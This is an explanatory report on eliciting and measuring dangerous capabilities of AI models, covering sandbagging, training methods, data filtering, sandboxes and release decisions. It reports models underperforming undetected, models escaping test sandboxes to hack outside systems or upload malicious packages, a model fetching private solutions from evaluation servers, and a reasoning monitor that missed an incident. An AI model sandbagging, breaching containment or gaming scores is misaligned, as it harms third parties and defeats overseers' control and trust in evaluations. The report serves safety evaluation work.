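If a model did well on the training tasks but scored below its real ability on the dangerous-capability test, an evaluator might notice the gap. But under METR's guidelines, a much higher score on the development set is also a possible sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned the particular training tasks and not the general skill. The evaluator would still have to find out whether the model lacked the general skill or had it and underperformed.

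Jang and colleagues reported in April 2026 that specially prepared models kept scoring low through RL elicitation on biosecurity and AI research tasks, and that supervised training quickly recovered the ability. A flat score after RL therefore does not rule out a hidden ability, even if the run had no technical faults. Adding a round of supervised fine-tuning on good examples, where they exist, is a reasonable precaution. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in cybersecurity, though without professional-level examples.

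### From artificial locks to real models

In all these experiments, researchers had trained or instructed the models to underperform. It might be harder to elicit the full ability of a model that underperforms strategically without being trained or told to. Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways their models might differ from such a model. Theirs followed a simple rule about a password, while a real model's behaviour could depend on its situation in more complicated ways. They had also trained the locked models to perform well with the password, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to elicit. And the weak answers the models gave without the password were still attempts at the task, so RL had something to reinforce.

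One experiment addressed part of this concern. A lock added by fine-tuning might be easy to undo just because fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes to a model, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, that were locked from the start of training. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to a row of numbers. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, but the number was still small. A factor of four would hardly matter to an evaluator who needs one example, but it could matter to one who needs several hundred and has to pay experts to write them.

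Real sandbagging could be easier to catch than password-locking in one respect: without a built-in rule, a model might have to reason about whether it was being tested and how badly to do, and monitors could look for signs of this in its written reasoning. This is less reassuring than it was in 2025, because GPT-6 Astra was able to underperform undetected when OpenAI instructed it to. Taylor and colleagues also point out that a model that reasons about its strategy might adapt to the evaluator's attempts at elicitation, which their own models could not do.

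Redwood Research argues that the artificial results might carry over to real cases because supervised fine-tuning changes whatever increases the error on the examples. If a model performs badly because of its reasoning about the test, the simplest correction is to remove that reasoning, and the cause of the behaviour should make little difference. If this is right, models that researchers have locked in different ways should all respond to training on good examples.

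Supervised fine-tuning has mostly recovered hidden abilities so far. It worked when abilities were hidden behind passwords or the formatting of a prompt, in models that imitated weaker ones, and in models that Jang and colleagues had prepared to withstand RL. RL has had much more mixed results. It succeeded on code, but it failed on maths when the starting point was too weak, and it failed against the specially prepared models. A developer therefore has better grounds for trusting a low score after supervised training on good examples than after RL alone.

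However, researchers can check whether training recovers an ability only if they can already get the model to display it. If a model has a skill that nobody has managed to bring out, they have no password to reveal its true score. The tasks were also short, and The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, a report on the weak-supervision study, notes that a model doing agentic programming or research would have many more opportunities for subtle sabotage, such as reading the wrong data file.

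Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* describes its authors as "highly uncertain" about how difficult sandbagging is to prevent. They expect training to stop it easily in some domains and see little hope of that in others, though they think careful countermeasures would lower the risk substantially. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still named supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted way of recovering hidden abilities. The two established ways of studying sandbagging that it listed, locking a model by fine-tuning and instructing it to underperform, do not produce a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

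## Whether training uncovers an ability or teaches it

Researchers who recover an ability from a password-locked model know it was there, because they hid it themselves. With an ordinary model, a higher score after training could mean that the training uncovered an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. In the magic tricks example, training raised the helpful-only version's score from 45 to 55. The model may already have known the ten extra answers, or it may have worked out from the practice questions how tricks of that kind are done.

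The score of 55 mostly reflects the model if very little training was enough to reach it. If the training took thousands of good examples, the score also depends on those examples and the person who chose them, and another trainer with a different collection might have reached 50 or 65.

### Misuse and the model's own behaviour

An attacker who can retrain the model can reach the score of 55 whether training uncovers the ability or teaches it. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed a well-funded attacker, who could acquire a skill that costs $100 to teach as easily as one that costs $1 to reveal.

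Whether training uncovers an ability or teaches it matters more when the attacker has few resources. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an attacker may be able to bring out a latent ability, one that the model has but doesn't show. Teaching a new ability takes more information, so the barrier is higher and easier to predict.

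Whether training uncovers an ability or teaches it matters a great deal for judging the model's own behaviour. Nobody trains the model on a dangerous task during ordinary use, but an unusual prompt or situation might bring out a latent ability. Redwood Research wants generalization-bounding elicitation to cover this possibility. If the evaluator had to teach the ability, the released model doesn't have it, and the score after training overstates what the model might do unprompted. The model could still find missing information in a document or on the web, so a developer would also need to consider its tools.

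### How little training is enough

One way to tell whether training uncovered an ability or taught it is to measure how much training is needed to raise the score. A model can learn from a single example what kind of answer the evaluator wants, but it can't learn a whole field from one.

Donoway and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called excess description length (EDL). It applies to supervised fine-tuning and uses the usual measure of error there, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. With logarithms to base 2, the error is in bits. If e₁ is the model's error on the first example just before training on it, e₂ its error on the second, and so on, and e is the finished model's average error on new examples, then

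EDL = (e₁ − e) + (e₂ − e) + … + (eₙ − e)

The total measures how much the model absorbed from the examples that also helps it with new ones.

Two hypothetical models answer 100 multiple-choice questions about magic, each with four options. Before training, both models guess, so they give the right answer a probability of 0.25 and have an error of 2 bits per question. After training, both give it a probability of 0.9, and their error falls to about 0.15 bits.

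- One model already knows the subject, and a single question is enough to show it how to answer. Its error drops to 0.15 at once and stays there, so its EDL is 2 − 0.15, or about 1.85 bits.
- The other model knows nothing about magic, and its error falls steadily over the 100 questions. On average it is half of 1.85 bits above the final error, so its EDL is 100 × 0.925, or about 92 bits.

The two models have identical scores before and after training, but one absorbed 50 times as much as the other.

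EDL depends on the training method and the order of the examples. If the answers in the training data are random, EDL is near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions. Learning the format of the answers causes an early burst that an evaluator could mistake for learning the skill. The definition requires known right answers, so it doesn't apply directly to RL.

*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the pattern to whether the model already had relevant knowledge,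 which makes it less likely that the gains that took little information came from easier tasks.

An earlier paper led by Donoway, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limits the number of parameters that training can change. The researchers compared models straight after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, with the same models after full fine-tuning. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the difference in performance, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For a model that scored 20% after pretraining and 60% after full fine-tuning, that would mean scores of up to 40% and 58%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased, and this pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families.

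A rough calculation suggests that such gains are unlikely to come from new knowledge. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. Anything else the task requires must already be in the weights that training did not change.

These tests are more informative when a little training works than when it doesn't. If a model needs a lot of training, it may have lacked the ability, or the training examples may have been poor. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred multiple-choice answers to unlock an ability that the model certainly had.

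Evaluators can also check whether a gain carries over to tasks left out of the training. If practice on card tricks also improves a model's answers about vanishing acts, the model probably knew something about vanishing acts already, since the practice questions didn't explain them. But it may instead have learned a general skill, such as how to reason about misdirection. A lack of carry-over also doesn't mean that the ability is missing. In the auditing game, Oak had a hidden skill at hacking, and training on other subjects did almost nothing to reveal it.

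### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Another test is to give the model many attempts at a task before the RL training. If it sometimes succeeds, training may only have made success more frequent. Researchers have used this test in a long dispute about RL with verifiable rewards, a method in which a program checks each answer.

The 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compares models before RL (base models) and after it on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, RL raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share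 of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

To check whether the base models were just guessing well, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them itself. That comparison covered only two problems, so it adds little to the results from repeated attempts.

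They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, produced a model that beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. An evaluator who uses a stronger model's solutions to bring out a hidden ability may therefore also be teaching the model. This could partly explain why one worked solution raised Oak's hacking score more than the password did.

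Two papers from November 2026 support the sceptical view. Verma reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop would equal one problem on a 30-problem test. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* concludes from experiments with arithmetic that RL changes which outputs a model tends to produce, but not how it represents reasoning errors internally.

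The 2025 comparison left open whether much more RL would change the result. One of its programming models had received 832 steps of RL, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. NVIDIA researchers, however, argued that year in *ProRL* that prolonged RL does expand the range of problems a model can solve.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in the overall score at many attempts can hide new abilities. Suppose a model's true success rate on a problem is 1/8. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically zero, so further practice on that problem can't improve the model's score at 256 attempts. But it can narrow the model's range of approaches and lower its score on other problems. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised single-attempt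 success from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then tracked individual problems and found that ordinary RL made some solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, although the model could no longer solve a larger number that it had been able to solve before. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model's score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. In their description of RL, failures earn a reward of −1, so a model can learn to avoid what it tried even if nothing has worked yet.

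Chance probably accounts for some of the problems that changed category, since a model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has about a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts. The rise above the base model's overall score is better evidence of a real gain.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how better reliability can turn into something that looks like a new ability. If a task has five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the task with probability

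0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the probability becomes

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

The model has about a 27% chance of completing the task at least once in 128 attempts before training, and about a 77% chance of doing so in eight attempts after training.

To test whether training uncovers an ability or teaches it, researchers trained models on single operations in four algebraic systems that were unlikely to appear in any existing training data. They then gave the models problems that required two to five operations in a row, which the models had never practised. Accuracy on these problems correlated with accuracy on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. RL enabled the models to solve some problems they previously couldn't, but made them worse at others, including some single operations.

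Much of the disagreement with the sceptics is about what counts as an ability. Wang and colleagues accept that RL may not give a model new knowledge, but say that a model lacks an ability if it fails every attempt researchers can realistically make. By that standard, the five-step task is a new ability. Someone who counts any success, however rare, would say the base model could already do it. For misuse, the practical standard is usually better, because an attacker who needs five steps to work and can't tell which attempt succeeded gets little from a model that succeeds once in 400 tries.

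Evidence from agents also suggests that RL can add abilities, though it isn't conclusive. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent whose best score in two attempts, after three rounds of RL, was higher than the base model's best in 16. However, in the 2025 comparison, the base model often took the lead only after more than 16 attempts, so a test that stops at 16 could miss this.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can teach new abilities, in this case by using a curriculum, which arranges tasks so that a model can learn in stages. This fits the star-network experiment, where easier puzzles made it possible to learn a hard one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still treats the debate as unresolved. It suggests that RL mainly improves reliability on tasks a model can already do,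 and may unlock new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability.

Evaluators can use these findings without settling whether RL uncovers abilities or teaches them. If a model's score on a dangerous task rises after RL, giving the pre-RL version several hundred attempts would show how much of the improvement it was already capable of. The result would be less certain for tasks that take hours, because few evaluators could run that many attempts.

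### Models that never saw the material

The clearest cases are models whose developers removed a subject from the pretraining data. If such a model does well on the subject after fine-tuning, it must have learned much of what it knows about the subject during fine-tuning.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on sensitive biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9% from the final stage. They tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using harmless questions. The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions, and their general abilities did not suffer.

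The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on related text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, while safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

Training on 300 million tokens is far more than it takes to reveal a latent ability, which sometimes needs only one example, but it is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens originally used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider it a large amount, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. The family of tests and datasets they drew on cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

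The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The missing knowledge therefore limits a model much less when it has a search tool. The experiments used only one size of model and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether a larger model would resist fine-tuning equally well on longer tasks.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable data. They treat the 10,000 steps as the most that recovery takes, whereas O'Brien and colleagues emphasise how long the models resisted it.

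Their own experiments used protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and filtered viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 for viral proteins. For the filtered models it rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the two groups improved by almost exactly the same amount.

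Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost grew with model size, but fine-tuning even the largest model took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable" and notes that developers have sometimes cited it as a reason they can release weights openly.

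The filtered models needed far more than a hint, so fine-tuning taught them something, but the computing cost less than a hundred dollars. An attacker with that much money and the right data could ignore the difference between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. However, the cost could be much higher for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and predicting missing parts of proteins is a narrower task than helping someone carry out a biology project.

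OpenAI used a milder form of filtering for gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets to about half their usual size. To see whether this reduction weakened the model, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the reduction. The two models scored similarly on general tests. They also performed similarly in biology after the researchers trained both to stop refusing, so the tests detected no substantial effect from the reduction.

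The researchers took this as a sign that an attacker might not gain much quickly by giving gpt-oss more biology data, but they did not test this. The comparison is also less direct than the experiments with filtered models, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data. Halving a dataset removes much less knowledge than removing a whole subject, since a fact that appears in 20 documents will probably still appear in about ten.

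## Isolated environments for training and testing

An evaluator can train a model on multiple-choice biology questions with little more than the questions and the right answers. Training it to hack a computer or search the web requires real tools, because the model has to run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. The whole process also has to run without people. If a model made 16 attempts at each of the 264 hacking challenges that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss, one pass through them would take 4,224 attempts, too many to set up and score by hand.

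### The parts of an environment

Evaluators run these attempts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a model can act without reaching real systems. A typical one has these parts:

- A container is a walled-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. Each attempt starts in a fresh copy, so that nothing left over from one attempt can help or hinder another.
- The permitted tools determine what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a command line, some security-testing software and a web browser.
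- A scorer turns each attempt into a number. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a program can compare the model's answer with the hidden string. Written answers are harder to score, and OpenAI had another model, GPT-4o, grade the short answers in the ProtocolQA biology test.
- Logs record the model's commands, their results and its written reasoning, so that researchers can find out how it got its score.
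- Network limits determine what the model can reach outside the container.

A faulty grader does more damage in RL than in an ordinary test. If a grader accepts one in 50 wrong answers, the test score will be at most about 2 percentage points too high. During RL, the model may produce the kind of wrong answer that the grader accepts, and training will then make such answers more common.

### Separate sets of tasks

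The evaluator also needs separate tasks for training, deciding when to stop, and the final test. To limit overfitting, researchers test saved versions of the model on tasks left out of training, and stop training when the score no longer improves. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for cybersecurity, it did this with Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. It first removed a few challenges that overlapped with its other sets.

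Using the final test to decide when to stop would inflate the result. Suppose an evaluator saves ten versions of a model during training, and the true success rate of each is 50%. On a test of 100 questions, the standard deviation of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations too high. The evaluator would then report a score of about 58% for a model that really gets 50%. Testing the chosen version on fresh questions removes this error.

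### Leaked answers

Guides to solving public hacking challenges are often online, so a model with a browser may be able to look up the answer. In the magic tricks example, suppose the answers to 20 of the 100 questions are on the web. The helpful-only version would get about 9 of those 20 right without looking them up. Looking up the other 11 would raise its score from 45 to 56, about the same as after task training, although the model had learned nothing about magic.

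If the model can find answers to its training tasks online, RL reinforces looking them up instead of solving the problems, because looking them up works nearly every time. If the final test has no answers online, the model may do no better than it did before training, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it was already near its limit.

To keep online solutions from inflating the gpt-oss scores, Wallace and colleagues had o3 search repeatedly for websites with solutions or source code for each challenge, then blocked them all. They also blocked any page that contained the hidden string or the name of the challenge, except for a few challenges named after common cybersecurity terms. For the biology test ProtocolQA, they blocked certain sources, including a website that hosts laboratory procedures.

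The researchers did not see the model use its browser to cheat. Browsing rarely helped in cybersecurity, which also suggests that the blocks worked. But blocking websites doesn't help if a solution was already in the model's pretraining data, which is possible because the challenges came from public competitions. TroubleshootingBench was better protected against this because experts wrote down procedures that they had used in the laboratory and that were not online. This took a lot of work, as the experts submitted more than 100 procedures and OpenAI kept 52 after checking their quality.

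Newer models may search for answers more actively. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that noticed other systems had already solved its problem and tried to retrieve their private solutions. A list of blocked websites would not have prevented this, because the model tried to get them from the evaluation's own servers.

### What simulated tasks leave out

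OpenAI's five simulated networks required longer chains of actions than the hacking challenges, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the networks were still simpler than a real company's systems. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. A real intruder also has to avoid being noticed, sometimes for weeks, and a score based only on whether the model reached its goal doesn't measure that.

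These omissions mostly make the simulation easier than a real operation. The study therefore takes a poor score as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks, but does not take a good score as proof that it has reached High. A model that fails the test might still succeed in a real attack, because a real network may contain careless mistakes that no designer thought to simulate, and a real attacker can choose the weakest of thousands of targets, while the model in the test has to attack the one it is given.

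The biology tests, most of them harmless stand-ins, are even further from real work. TroubleshootingBench comes closest to the laboratory. Its questions describe the outcome of a real procedure with an error added to one step, and the model has to work out what went wrong. Many of the errors concern physical technique, such as how to break up a tissue sample. But the question already includes the key observation, which a beginner in the laboratory might miss or describe badly. The model also doesn't have to obtain materials or carry out its own advice.

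This gap is hard to close with RL, which trains a model on thousands of scored attempts. A program can check a hacking attempt as soon as it ends, but a laboratory experiment may take days and can't be repeated that many times. Evaluators therefore train models on written questions, and have to assume that a model that gives better answers would also give more useful help in practice.

### Realism and containment

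The simplest way to make a test more realistic is to connect it to the internet. Attackers have web access, and browsing accounted for a good part of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. But a model that can fetch a web page can also send data out, and it may be able to reach other people's systems through a connection to a search engine.

The gpt-oss study blocked a list of sites to protect the scores, not to contain the model, which could still reach the rest of the web. That may have been acceptable for a model that failed on all five simulated networks without hints, but it would be much riskier for one with Critical cyber capabilities. Capability tests are also more dangerous than ordinary use because evaluators usually switch off the safeguards that would block an attack. Task training makes a model without those safeguards more skilled, so the sandbox has to provide more of the protection.

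### Containment failures in 2026

In 2026, models from several developers reached real systems during testing or training. The table lists the main incidents.

| Model's developer | Where the incident arose | Internet access | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal test of how efficiently it could train a small language model | Blocked, but the model got around the restrictions | Posted its results publicly |
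| OpenAI (July) | Cybersecurity test | Blocked, but the models got around the restrictions | Broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | Cybersecurity tests before release | Left open by mistake | Gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute | Allowed on purpose | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet |
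| Meta | Work with an outside testing company | Left open by mistake | Hacked another organisation's system |
| OpenAI (September) | Training on a task that involved search | Blocked, but the model got around the restrictions | Gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot |

Only the last of these arose in training. The published accounts attribute none of them to RL elicitation of a dangerous capability. The AI Security Institute's case differs from the others because, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The sandbox did not fail, but the model still did things nobody had authorised. The account of Meta's incident comes from *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

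In OpenAI's July incident, test answers leaked and containment failed. The agents were trying to obtain the answers to the test, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. A scorer that checks only the final answer gives a stolen answer the same credit as one the agent worked out itself, so a breach of the sandbox can make the score unreliable as well as harm other people.

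### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic added a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four arose in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

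In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. An internal research model also broke into real systems, but stopped once it realised they were real. Anthropic first thought the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. After further analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly.

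Telling a model that nothing is real may make it more willing to show the skill the evaluator is measuring, but it also gives the model a reason to ignore signs that the isolation has failed. Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

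Anthropic's search for other incidents shows why logs matter. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million, including transcripts from RL environments. A filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of these (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly good evidence that nothing comparable happened in Anthropic's RL training, although an automated search can miss things, as the first one did.

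Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It has since strengthened its environments and monitoring, and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In tests, new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

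### OpenAI's pauses and new controls

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let jobs resume one by one as it checked them. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and an outside evaluator might struggle to provide that extra computing.

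These changes did not prevent the September incident. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* attributes part of the trouble to a failed halt mechanism. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

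OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described new offline environments for training and evaluation. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had resumed RL by then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the full system. According to 日本時事新聞, it has three layers of isolation: sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate each job from the computer it runs on, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI continually has its strongest models try to get through these layers so that it can find weaknesses first.

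A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. For research on the most advanced models, output also stops if Control Room fails. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, without waiting for people to decide what to do. Detection still takes time, and a capable model could do a good deal in 15 minutes. OpenAI accepts that isolation alone can't contain its most capable models, and monitors all of their output during research.

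If OpenAI repeated the gpt-oss study with one of its most advanced models under these controls, it would have to replace the live browsing in the biology training with an offline substitute, such as a stored collection of web pages. Researchers could search the whole collection in advance, which would make leaked answers easier to remove. But if the collection lacked pages that an attacker could find, the score would underestimate what the attacker could get the model to do.

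### The European Commission's inquiries

In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

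Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission may open formal investigations in December, though they could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the rules.

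The AI Act exempts research, but the scope of the exemption is disputed. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The answer would also affect task training, which developers carry out before release in the same kind of environment. If the lawyers are right, the Act might not cover a breach that happened while a developer was following the EU code by matching the elicitation methods of likely attackers. The exemption is easiest to defend for experiments whose effects stay inside the laboratory, but these incidents involved break-ins at other organisations.

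## From test scores to decisions about release

Once a developer has trained a model on a dangerous task and tested it, it has to decide what the score means for release. A score above the threshold is a reason to keep the weights private. A score below it supports release only in combination with four premises:

1. The developer's training was at least as strong as an adversary's would be.
2. The tests track the real harm, so a model that does badly on them could not contribute much to it.
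3. The developer fixed the threshold before seeing the score.
4. The result will stay true after release, for as long as people use the weights.

If all four premises hold, releasing the weights adds little risk of severe harm. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss gives the most support to the premise about training and the least to the one about the threshold.

### Training as strong as an adversary's

OpenAI probably trained gpt-oss better than any single attacker of the kind it assumed could have. Wallace and colleagues say a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology data. They also had the model answer each tacit knowledge question several times and used its most common answer, but this did not improve the score.

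After an open release, however, many groups can train the model, and the most successful one can share its version with the rest. Suppose the developer in the magic tricks example publishes the weights because the trained score of 55 is below its threshold of 60. A hundred groups then train the helpful-only version, which starts at 45. If their gains average 10 points with a standard deviation of 4, the best of the hundred will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

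45 + 10 + 2.5 × 4 = 65

This assumes that the average group is as good as the developer. Most groups would do worse than OpenAI, so the effect for gpt-oss would be smaller. Still, the best of a hundred adversaries may do better than a developer that has matched a typical one.

### Tests that track the harm

OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on how much a model helps novices. The gpt-oss study scored the model on questions about difficult steps, but did not measure how novices performed with the model's help.

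A low score on one of these steps is reassuring if an attacker needs the step and can't get help with it elsewhere. Someone with years of laboratory experience may be able to find mistakes in a procedure without a model, so a low score on that skill is a poor guide to how much the model could help them.

The comparison with o3 avoids the need to translate scores into harm, but it relies heavily on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and withdraw the model if that judgement proved wrong, but it could not do either with gpt-oss.

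### Results that last

Better scaffolds and training methods can only raise the capabilities people can get from a fixed set of weights. A safety margin allows for some of this increase, but nobody knows how much these methods will improve over several years.

A released model's absolute risk tends to rise over time, but its marginal risk usually falls because newer open-weight models overtake it. A developer that published a model because attackers already had something equally good can therefore expect that justification to get stronger, while one that published because the model was not dangerous in absolute terms can expect its justification to get weaker.

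### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues set out to find how gpt-oss compared with existing models, how much stronger elicitation could raise its scores, and how easily outsiders could raise them too. They left the decision about gpt-oss's risk level to a wider process, in which OpenAI also considers threat models and safeguards.

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight in this study than in earlier releases, because it could do little about gpt-oss once the model was public. That seems at least as good a reason to worry about absolute risk, since OpenAI could not correct a mistake about it.

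A mistake was most likely in biology. In July 2025, less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had published a system card for ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that it treated as High in biology. In cybersecurity, it considered its best released models well below High.

The evidence on marginal risk in biology was mostly reassuring. On most of OpenAI's own tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, on which both the released and the trained gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models by a statistically significant margin. This result deserves some weight because TroubleshootingBench was the test closest to laboratory work and the least likely to have leaked. The authors accepted that the release might add some new capability in biology, but judged the addition small.

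OpenAI did not publish the score at which it would have kept the weights private. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the decision was, or whether any plausible result would have changed it.

### METR's review

In October 2025 METR published an account of its review of the study. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit the account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The reference was part of METR's discussion of the criteria for High capability, the subject of its main criticism. METR says its conclusions did not change.

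OpenAI wanted only recommendations that would improve elicitation or add tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. The time limit made sense for a company preparing a release, but it excluded slower methods that an attacker could use later.

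METR also began its work before it could see results for gpt-oss. OpenAI gave it an early draft with preliminary results for o4-mini, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the trained o4-mini taking the tests. METR and other reviewers then questioned the researchers. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments with the reviewers' advice in mind, and METR later checked the published study against its recommendations.

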